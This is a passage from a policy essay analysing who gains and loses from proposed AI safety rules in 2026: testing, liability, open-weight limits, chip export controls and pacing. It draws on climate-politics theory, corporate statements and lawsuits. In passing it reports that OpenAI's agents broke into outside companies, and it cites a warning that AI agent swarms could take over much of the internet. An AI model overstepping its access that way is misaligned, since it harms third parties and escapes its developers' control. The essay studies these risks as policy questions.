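The objection exposes a gap in the analogy with climate change. Rising seas damage beach houses but not oil fields, so beach house owners have their own financial reason to fight climate change. Extinction would destroy the value of every asset, so an investor who sells AI shares and buys farmland is no safer. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) made this point as a joke by drafting a warning to investors that a company's products might cause the collapse of civilization. The asset revaluation argument applies much better to cyberattacks or an engineered pandemic,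 which would hurt some owners far more than others. With extinction, people's financial interests differ only in how much the rules would cost them, and nobody has a special financial interest in prevention.

### If AI safety has no solar industry

Climate policy has support from sizable industries that benefit from it. Solar manufacturers sell more when governments restrict fossil fuels, and some car companies that hope to profit from electric vehicles now back policies they once resisted. By contrast, the firms that test AI models or guard against their misuse are much smaller than the developers. Solar panels can also replace coal, but safety tests cannot replace AI models, so strict AI rules do not shift sales to a safer competitor in the same way.

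Some developers do favour rules. Unlike oil companies, several leading AI companies began with people who worried about the product. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* gives the example of Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's DeepMind, who wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2007. In June 2026, days after filing to sell shares, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Those conditions fit the free-rider view better than the conflict view.

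A firm may also back a costly policy out of self-interest because it would hurt competitors more, which Colgan, Green and Hale call strategic repositioning. If a testing law costs a large developer $1 billion but drives out a small rival whose customers are worth $1.5 billion, the large developer comes out $0.5 billion ahead. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman suspects that this partly explains the largest companies' calls for regulation. In *The Tragedy of AI Governance* (2023), he adds that companies have every incentive to release more powerful models with few guardrails. Companies with this motive would favour rules that burden newcomers and would probably withdraw their support if a rule threatened the leaders themselves.

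Other opponents of the industry have concerns unrelated to catastrophic risk. Resources cites an estimate that local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of American data-centre projects. Leicht notes in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* that a dockworkers' union blocked automation at American ports, and expects AI to threaten many workers who are richer, more numerous and more widely spread. These groups could help pass AI laws, but they mostly want to protect jobs and neighbourhoods and keep electricity bills down. If one county blocks a data centre, the developer may build it in the next county instead.

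Donors can partly make up for the missing industry. In *The Flood*, Leicht welcomes political money for AI safety but warns that narrow, conspicuous spending provokes a backlash. The objection still seems largely right for now, because supporters of AI rules have to rely on voters, donors and ambitious officials, without an industry that grows whenever they win. On this view, AI safety laws are likely to be harder to pass and easier to repeal than climate laws.

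### If rivalry between states is sharper in AI

Some governments expect military advantages from AI that they do not expect from burning more coal. A government could therefore refuse to limit AI even if its own companies did not object to limits.

Security officials have their own reasons to distrust cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research could improve a rival's AI. Joint research could also reveal secrets, since studying how AI might attack a country's infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

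American chip policy supports the objection. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), the United States moved in November 2026 to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, days before Trump warned against rules that would "stifle" the industry. A government that restricts the market for its own country's chips can evidently impose costs on powerful owners when it sees a rival. But the restriction also holds back Chinese developers, which may benefit American ones, so the policy could still be explained by who gains and who loses.

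The reply works better for some rules than for others, because rivalry is a good reason to resist a speed limit but a poor one to resist liability for harm to a company's own customers. Rivalry has also failed to protect a strategic industry in the past. Leicht notes that the growth of American nuclear power stalled after the Three Mile Island accident, during the Cold War, even though both superpowers wanted the technology.

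International rivalry may explain more about China than the interests of domestic owners do. Wilson's scheme describes democracies, and Chesterman notes that between 2020 and 2023 Beijing broke up technology companies and cut their share value by trillions of dollars. Chinese AI companies probably have much less power than American ones to block a rule their government wants.

### How far scholars have applied the view to AI

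No published study appears to apply asset revaluation to AI by name. Callander's short chapter comes closest, but it covers the industry and not owners exposed to AI's dangers, and it offers an argument without data. Research on lobbying is further along. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kevin Wei and colleagues on how AI companies influence policy, and a 2025 paper by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge on the use of "AI safety" against regulatory oversight.

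Most comparisons of AI with climate change use the free-rider explanation. Blomquist and colleagues treat safety as a global public good, and Dasdan treats AI governance as a coordination failure. *From Science to Politics* (Mou and Yuan, 2026) takes from climate policy a model of gradual global cooperation in which politics follows scientific consensus. Resources gives advice closer to the distributive view, recommending payments to communities that host data centres, help for displaced workers and a public fund that invests part of AI's profits.

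The division of AI assets into those that create risk and those exposed to it is inferred from climate politics, as is the expectation that a rule would strengthen its own supporters. Even for climate change, scholars have paid far less attention to the coalition against green policy than to the one for it, according to Colgan and Genovese.

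## Who gains and who loses from each kind of AI safety rule

A law that makes AI companies test their models delays OpenAI and Anthropic but barely affects Nvidia, which designs most of the chips they use. A ban on selling those chips to China takes customers from Nvidia and shields OpenAI and Anthropic from Chinese competitors. Companies that lose from one AI safety rule can gain from another, so a coalition that blocks a testing law may split over a chip export ban.

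The table gives the direct effect of the seven rules on eleven groups if the United States adopts each rule for frontier developers and aims the chip controls at China. A plus marks a gain, a minus a loss, a zero little effect, and a question mark an effect that could go either way. The signs leave out the lower risk of catastrophe, which everyone shares. Most of the signs are inferences from how each group makes its money, because few of these rules have existed long enough for anyone to measure their effects.

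| | Testing | Inside evaluators | Incident reports | Liability | Open-weight limits | Chip controls | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | ? | ? | − | − | + | + | ? |
| Frontier developers that are behind | − | − | − | − | ? | + | ? |
| Open-weight developers and investors | − | − | − | − | − | ? | ? |
| Nvidia and other chip makers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | − | − | − |
| Cloud and data-centre owners | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? | ? | − |
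| Firms that only use AI | ? | + | + | + | − | 0 | ? |
| Independent evaluators | + | + | + | + | 0 | 0 | + |
| Insurers and security firms | + | + | + | ? | ? | 0 | ? |
| Workers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| Consumers | ? | + | + | + | − | 0 | ? |
| Security agencies | + | + | + | 0 | ? | + | ? |

### Leading developers and the companies behind them

Reporting and evaluation rules cost a leading developer little relative to its revenue. Under the framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026, a company would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, so compliance would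 take about 0.03% of it. For a competitor with revenue of $500 million, the same $20 million would be 4%, a share 130 times as large.

A government's power to block a model could cost far more. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House flagged a security flaw, Anthropic disputed its severity, and export controls then forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's revenue in May was running at $47 billion a year, so three weeks of sales would be about $2.7 billion, a rough upper limit on the sales it lost.

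In return, a leader bound by a common rule need not worry that its rivals will skip the same work. Whether this is worth the delay depends on how the leader compares with its rivals. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would change little there but a lot at a company without them.

Liability is different because it costs rich companies the most. No company can pay more than it owns, so a $1 billion judgment takes only $20 million from a start-up with $20 million in assets, but the full $1 billion from a leading developer.

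Pacing rules can protect or erase a company's lead, depending on their design. Suppose the leader is six months of work ahead of the next company. If a law halves everyone's speed, the second company needs a year to do that work, so the lead doubles in calendar time. A ceiling on capabilities until safeguards improve would instead make the leader wait while its rival catches up.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. That is true of the speed limit but not of the ceiling. Yet in November he supported a ceiling in the form of capability thresholds, which a model may pass only with matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that he prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power because they reward companies for making models safer. A leader with the best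 safeguards would pass each threshold first, and Anthropic may well expect to be that company. If it is wrong about its safeguards, it will lose its lead under this rule.

### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

Critics on the right and the left accuse large AI companies of seeking rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, calls Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning the use of a regulator to shut out competition. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the policy adviser Eric Miller compares the strategy to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug gets through. He argues that only rich companies could pay for testing and that a ten-person start-up could not staff a compliance department.

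Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the charge from the opposite political direction. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would have the government impose practices that Anthropic has already adopted. He would prefer that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforce the rules aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

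Some of the critics have commercial interests. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in start-ups, said in 2024 that they would support any candidate who backed their "little tech" agenda. Masnick (2026) finds this hollow because Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest technology companies. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, warns that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI want could create an oligopoly. He is harder to dismiss because he owns a stake in Anthropic that an oligopoly would make more valuable. But he also invests in start-ups, so he has financial interests on both sides.

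Amodei's main answer is that the rules he wants exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework covers a model only if it took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and its developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Miller's ten-person start-up would be exempt. Kahn adds that food safety rules may slightly favour restaurant chains, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

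The exemption does not protect a company that has just outgrown it. A developer whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would gain $2 million in sales but incur the $20 million cost described above. It might hold off growing or sell itself to a larger company. The threshold may also change. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants yearly reviews and an eventual switch from computing power to capabilities, because dangerous models will probably become cheaper to train. A small company that could build such a model might then lose its exemption, which would make sense for safety but weaken the promise to small firms.

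The charge that safety rules protect incumbents therefore seems mostly wrong about start-ups and partly right about mid-sized challengers. Whether it is right about Anthropic's motives is a separate question, and the best evidence comes from rules where the company's interest conflicts with its stated purpose.

Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models, although it would remove cheap competition for Anthropic. In its July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic said that banning American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping terrorists or foreign armies, who would ignore the ban. Karpf complained that Amodei wanted only rules that helped Anthropic, but two months later, according to Parekh, Amodei wrote that complying with regulation should not shield AI companies from lawsuits. Chip controls don't help in judging his motives,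 because they serve both Anthropic's business and its safety goals.

Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. That warning still applies, because a proposal that Congress has not adopted has not yet constrained anyone.

### Open-weight developers and the firms that use their models

A size threshold spares small firms because it depends on who builds a model. A limit on open-weight release can still hurt them, because it binds the publisher, which may be as large as Meta or Alibaba, while much of the loss falls on the firms that download the model. Suppose a start-up spends $20,000 a month running an open model and would have to pay $100,000 a month for similar work from a closed one. If the open model is no longer available, the start-up pays $960,000 more a year, and exempting it from the rule would not restore its access to the model.

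In July 2026, Harry Godfrey, who runs the Little Tech Association, a group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, called a ban an "existential threat" to hundreds of companies that use open models, as *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports. His comment was prompted by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the price. Parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models, and 77 organisations signed a letter against limits on open weights, according to PPC Land.

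Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed, as did Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, so a theory that predicts companies' politics from their assets would have put them on the other side. They may have signed because they publish some open models too, or because signing is an easy way to please software developers. None of the three leading closed developers has publicly asked for a ban on open-weight models, the rule that would help them most.

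Mandatory testing could still work as a partial ban on open models. Anthropic wants the same tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. An open and a closed model could have identical knowledge of dangerous viruses and both be trained to refuse questions about them. The closed model's developer can watch for suspicious customers and cut them off, but anyone who downloads the open model can retrain it until it stops refusing. If the test were whether a determined criminal could get help, the closed model would probably pass and the open one fail.

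Anthropic replies that testing should decide whether open models are riskier, and points to research on training methods that might make them safer. If those methods work, capable open models could pass the tests. Until then, open-weight developers have good reason to fear being held to the same test as everyone else. Less capable models, including most from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

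Incident reporting and liability rules are also harder on open-weight developers, who cannot see what users do with a downloaded model. Chip controls help American developers by weakening their Chinese competitors.

### Nvidia and the fight over chip sales to China

In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Rules on testing or liability barely affect the data-centre business, but rules that limit who can buy chips, or reduce how many anyone needs, affect it directly.

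Nvidia's interest in open models comes from its customer base. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Smaller clouds, industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion. Sales to this second group grew 195% in a year, while sales to the large cloud companies grew about 71%. Open models give the faster-growing group a reason to own or rent chips instead of buying answers from OpenAI. Nvidia has also agreed to acquire Hugging Face, the website where developers share open models.

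Nvidia's dispute with Anthropic is mainly about China. Since 2022 American companies have needed licences to sell their most advanced AI chips there. On December 2, 2025, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, asked a Senate subcommittee to resist pressure to sell chips as good as Nvidia's powerful H200 to China. That month Trump allowed the sale of H200s to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case.

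Senators responded with bills to tighten the controls again, an effort that Nvidia and the White House had already fought once. *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (Sleepy 2026), a Chinese article hostile to Anthropic, traces the bills to a network of officials, donors and researchers around the company and lists the company's political donations. The article shows that Anthropic lobbied and gave money, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic caused the controls, because many senators had their own reasons to support them. At a hearing on December 3, 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that both parties were "of one mind" on the matter (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

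Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that day and gave three principles in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026): the world's AI should run on American technology, America should get the best chips first and more of them than anyone else, and open models are important to American innovation. The first implies selling widely, since a country that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from somebody else. Huang also said that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he conceded people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

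Amodei says China cannot build better models than the United States without American chips, because its own factories make too few. He fears that an authoritarian government with the best AI would gain lasting military superiority. Miller answers that American export controls on chips have backfired by leading Beijing to spend billions on a chip industry that now competes with America's. Both can be right if the controls weaken China for some years and strengthen it later. The early years matter more if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

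The amount of money at stake depends on whether Nvidia has chips to spare. It forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming none from data-centre chips in China. Suppose it could sell $10 billion of H200s there in a quarter, with its usual gross margin of about 75%. The chips would cost $2.5 billion to make, the US government would take another $2.5 billion, and Nvidia would keep $5 billion. If it made the same $10 billion of sales elsewhere, it would keep $7.5 billion.

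With spare capacity, the ban costs Nvidia $5 billion a quarter in this example. If its suppliers are already at full capacity and every chip has another buyer, a sale to China replaces a more profitable one, unless the Chinese customer pays a third more. ABC News reports that factories and memory makers are struggling to meet demand, which suggests the ban costs Nvidia less today than the rhetoric implies. The larger loss would come later, if Chinese customers grew used to Chinese chips.

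Anthropic, by contrast, has a commercial interest in limiting chip sales to China. It competes with Chinese developers and buys enormous amounts of computing power, so the limits could weaken its rivals and lower the prices it pays. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia's Jensen Huang of putting profit before national security. Anthropic can avoid the same accusation only because its commercial interest and the security argument both favor the limits.

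Pacing AI development could matter more to Nvidia than China does. Parekh points out that a cap on computing power would cut demand for chips directly, while capability thresholds would not. Nvidia has committed to $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, and would be stuck with many of them if its customers stopped expanding.

### Cloud and data-centre owners

The companies that own data centres face a similar danger, because chips lose value quickly whether or not anyone uses them. Chatham House, a British think tank, cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. International Energy Agency figures reported by ABC News imply more than $700 billion for five large technology companies. If a cloud company owns $100 billion of chips that last five years, leaving them idle for three months costs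 it $5 billion.

Open-weight limits could help or hurt data-centre owners. Microsoft, which signed the July letter, rents computers to people who run open models as well as to developers of closed ones. Chip controls also have mixed effects, because they leave more chips for American data centres but take away Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad.

Amazon's part in the June 2026 crackdown shows that a cloud owner's interests can conflict. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off the events that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and rents it computing power, so it stood to lose from the shutdown. But it also runs computer systems for many businesses, which a hacker with a powerful model could attack. Such an owner can favour caution when the danger to its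 other customers looks large enough.

### Evaluators, insurers and security firms

Independent evaluators gain from almost every rule, but there are few of them. If ten frontier developers each had to host 20 evaluators paid $400,000 a year, the whole market would be worth $80 million a year, or roughly an hour and a half of Nvidia's revenue. That pay is about what Karpf says Anthropic offers entry-level staff. A group that small could not support AI safety rules the way the solar industry supports climate policy.

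Karpf also doubts that evaluators could stay independent. If they earn far less than the engineers they work beside, they will apply for jobs at the company they are inspecting. If the company pays them as much as its engineers, they have a reason to please it. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron's collapse in 2001. He says bank supervisors can do the job because the government places them in the banks.

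Anthropic's framework tries to keep evaluators independent of developers. It requires that evaluators have no financial ties to the developer, and proposes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one. But the developer would still hire and pay the evaluator, which is itself a financial tie. Evaluators would be more independent if a public agency paid them from a levy on all developers.

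Security firms would get work from rules that require companies to run tests and probe their own defences, though they might lose business if the rules led to fewer attacks. Insurers want incident reports because they need data to set prices. Liability rules bring them customers but also expose them to many losses at once, which they handle badly. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. If all 1,000 firms rely on one AI model that has a 1% yearly chance of failing everywhere at once, the expected yearly loss is still $100 million, but in a year when the model fails the insurer owes $10 billion.

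### Workers, consumers and other grievances

Most safety rules do little for people worried about their jobs, their electricity bills or their children's use of chatbots, some of whom could be allies of AI safety. For example, a tested model can replace a call-centre worker just as easily as an untested one.

| Grievance | Safety rule that would help | What would address it directly |
|---|---|---|
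| Lost jobs | Pacing, while it lasts | Wage insurance, tax breaks for employers that keep their staff |
| Electricity bills | Pacing by a cap on computing power | Charging AI companies for the price increases they cause |
| Children's safety | Liability, if it covers harm to users | Age limits, parental controls |

Amodei treats these as separate problems. In his June 2026 essay, he proposes wage insurance, which pays people part or all of the difference when they have to take a worse-paid job, and says AI companies should cover any rise in electricity prices. He thinks hostility to data centres is mostly an outlet for wider economic fears. Anthropic's testing framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, and leaves children's safety and consumer protection to the states.

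That separation makes the law cleaner, but it gives the allies little reason to stay together. A company could pay its neighbours' electricity bills and offer a safer chatbot for teenagers, as OpenAI did in August 2026, and win over many opponents without testing a single model for dangerous abilities. A cap on computing power would give the groups more reason to stay allied, since it would slow job losses, reduce demand for electricity and give safety researchers time. Nvidia and the cloud companies also have the most reason to fight this version of pacing.

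Some safety rules would make consumers wait longer for new models. Sacks predicts long queues of models waiting for approval. A month's delay to a better chatbot does most people little harm, but the same delay to an AI system that finds flaws in hospital software could do a great deal of harm if criminals already have a similar one. The June shutdown reminded customers that a government with the power to withdraw a model can interrupt their business.

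### Security agencies

Security agencies gain from rules that give them information about what AI models can do. Anthropic's framework would have developers share details of their security with a designated agency and report attempts to copy their models. Chip controls suit agencies that want to hold China back.

Security agencies have less reason to like restrictions on their own use of AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over whether it could use the company's Claude model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and a senior official later called the company hostile to soldiers. Kahn suggests that a law could exempt models built for national security, but thinks this would be a bad idea. An exemption would win security agencies' support, but it would remove protection where the harm might be greatest, because losing control of a military system could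 be worse than losing control of a chatbot.

The agencies have security reasons both to support and to oppose pacing. Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, but a rival's faster progress is also a security threat. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This argument is plausible for developers that copy, but weaker for any that could reach the frontier on their own.

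### What countries stand to gain or lose

The same rules divide countries as well as companies. The next table assumes that only the United States adopts them.

| | Testing, evaluators and liability | Open-weight limits | Chip controls on China | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Safer models, later releases | Fewer copies beyond recall, less competition | Longer lead, lost sales | More time for safety, perhaps a shorter lead |
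| China | Some protection at no cost | Fewer American users for its models | Less computing power, a sheltered chip industry | A chance to catch up, but weaker models to learn from |
| Countries that make chips or chip equipment | Little effect | Perhaps fewer buyers | Lost Chinese customers, closer ties to Washington | Fewer orders |
| Countries that import models | Protection at no cost, later access | Loss of a fallback | Uncertain | Uncertain |

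The United States has the most to lose from restraint because it has most of the leading companies. Chatham House argues that it therefore has no incentive to accept international limits on an industry it could regulate at home. The US government also has conflicting interests in chip sales to China. It wants China to have fewer chips, but under the December 2025 arrangement it would collect 25% of Nvidia's sales there.

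China wants advanced chips and objects most to inspection. Chatham House says China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to its companies' confidential model weights and training methods. But China does not oppose AI rules as such. Kahn notes that its laws on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's, and Amodei thinks Beijing might join an effort against AI-made biological weapons because a pandemic would hurt China too. If America restricted Kimi and similar open-weight models, Chinese developers would lose foreign users, whom they have worked hard to attract with low prices.

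Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's best chips and the Netherlands makes the machines for printing them, so both presumably gain when the world builds more data centres. Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny both to adversaries. A Dutch manufacturer would lose Chinese orders under that plan, and the alliance would have to offer it something in return. Scott complains that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A rule to stop this would also hurt the countries whose data centres rent out that access.

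Countries that import their AI models benefit when Americans test those models, and the only burden they bear is some delay. They resemble free-riders, but they also have no vote on the tests, and they worry more about access. After Washington briefly restricted foreign use of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the British government began to study how losing the best American models would affect the country. Kahn reports that it feared lower productivity and weaker defences against AI-assisted hackers. Open-weight models partly protect against such a cut-off, because no foreign government can switch off a copy already in London or Nairobi. Importing countries therefore have a strong reason to oppose limits on open-weight models, even though a dangerous one could harm them as much as anyone.

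Fear of losing access also leads countries that import AI to weaken their own laws. Chatham House finds that middle powers have become less willing to adopt strict rules, that many poorer countries prioritize access to computing power and data, and that France and Germany lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act to stay competitive. Some governments are trying to depend less on imports. Britain has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for domestic AI, together less than 1% of what the largest cloud companies were expected to spend in 2026 alone.

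## Do companies and governments hold back only because rivals will not?

If free-riding explains why AI rules are weak, we would expect companies and governments to be waiting for one another. We would expect them to act or refuse for domestic reasons, whatever their rivals do, if the cause is distributive conflict. The table applies the climate tests to AI and assesses the evidence up to December 2026.

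| Question | If free-riding explains weak rules | If distributive conflict does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a company slow down before a rule binds its rivals? | Only a little | Only if its owners lose little | Fits both |
| When one company holds back, do its rivals follow? | Partly | Only if it suits their owners | Fits both |
| Do companies support rules that bind all their rivals? | Yes | Only if they gain or lose little | Public appeals fit free-riding, some lobbying fits conflict |
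| Did other governments drop their rules when the United States did? | Yes, in the strong version | Only where opponents at home were strong | Fits conflict better, except in Britain |
| Do voters want rules only if China has them too? | Yes, in the strong version | No | Leans towards conflict, but the questions are imperfect |
| Do people who object that China will not stop relent if it offers to? | Yes, if they can check | No | Nobody has run the test |

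The strong version, in which nobody acts until others commit, is more plausible for AI than for climate change because AI safety depends so much on the least careful developer. The standard model allows some restraint without an agreement, so the top two rows can't be used to tell the explanations apart.

### From the June warning to the September replies

The slowdown episode of 2026 began in June with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which described how the company was handing more and more of its research to its own models. The trend points towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. Anthropic took the position of a conditional cooperator, favouring a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Lawfare quotes a similar statement, in which Anthropic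 expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too.

After its agents broke into outside companies that summer, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development and locked away the research prototype involved, without waiting for anyone else to act. This was in its own interest, since another breakout would have damaged its business first. The pause was either short or partial, since OpenAI had released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, by early September.

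The Pacing the Frontier letter followed on July 28, with 1,224 signatories. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" and, according to Axios, accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone. This is the free-rider view in the companies' own words, but the signatories gave up nothing by signing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted only the ability to pause later, not a pause now.

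Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, separated what his company would do alone from what it would do only with others. Amodei proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Amodei wrote that parts of this would need government support for legal reasons.
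- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

He also said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones behave, so he saw no good use for the extra time. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this account, Anthropic's earlier speed had nothing to do with what its rivals were doing, and neither theory includes that explanation.

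Within hours, Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept independent evaluators, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, agreed with the direction but wanted to work through the details. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that nobody knew how far any of them would go. Parekh adds that Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed and that Washington called the idea a hoax.

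Only Altman's reply contained a new commitment, and it matched the cheapest of the three steps. Evaluators cost a rich company little and make any later agreement easier to keep. The episode therefore shows some upward reciprocity, like that seen in climate policy, though no company had to give up revenue to take part.

Amodei has his own theory of why rivals copy, which he calls the race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that acts alone can make caution more attractive to the others, much as Hale says early climate action does. But he concedes that the method works best for a leader and that leading speeds up the whole field. The blogger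 Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the practices at the "top" are still woefully inadequate, so racing on both safety and capabilities is not worthwhile.

### The antitrust suit

On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. The plaintiffs in Buist v. Anthropic allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. They want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

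The plaintiffs have no leaked documents and rely on what the companies' leaders said in public. Amodei wrote that some safety talks between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake.

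The suit complicates the test, because antitrust law can punish companies for promising one another to slow down, which is the obvious way for them to build trust in an assurance game. An American company is legally free to slow down on its own, and can usually copy a rival's public decision to do so. When a company says it will slow down only with government help, it may fear its rivals or it may be following its lawyers' advice.

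Before the suit, Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny could deter useful cooperation such as joint safety testing, and looked for ways American policy could allow such cooperation. A waiver would also be informative, because if the companies could legally agree on a slower pace and still did not, antitrust law could not be the reason.

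The plaintiffs also lose from a slowdown, so the case is a small conflict between winners and losers. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible harm to paying subscribers. If slower improvement made a subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 5 million people, they would lose $120 million over a year, and triple damages would come to $360 million. The subscribers would share the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe with everyone on Earth.

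### Anthropic's speed-up

While Amodei was calling for a slower pace, his own company, Anthropic, was speeding up. Anthropic had invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study how much AI was accelerating its research. Over 11 weeks between August and October, METR's researchers looked at internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

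The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR had less than full access, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

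The difficulty of proving a slowdown to rivals is a plausible reason for not slowing down, and a serious obstacle to pacing. A company that wants rivals to believe it is slowing down has to let somebody see its research, but the details that would convince rivals could also help them race. An evaluator who sees everything and publishes only a conclusion would solve part of the problem, but rivals would then have to trust the evaluator.

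### What Anthropic did alone

On November 30 Amodei announced a set of voluntary steps and outlined the law he would like. He called the steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The table combines Parekh's list with an estimate of whether each step would leave Anthropic better off if no rival copied it.

| Step | Size | Benefit to Anthropic if no rival follows |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model helps to build better ones | 14 days | Little |
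| Delay the initial training of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better protection against theft of the model |
| Move technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards | Dozens already, more than 100 to follow | Some, if customers value safer models |
| Hold back the general release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | Fewer scandals and lawsuits |
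| Fix security flaws in its own systems | More than 18,000 flaws | Considerable |

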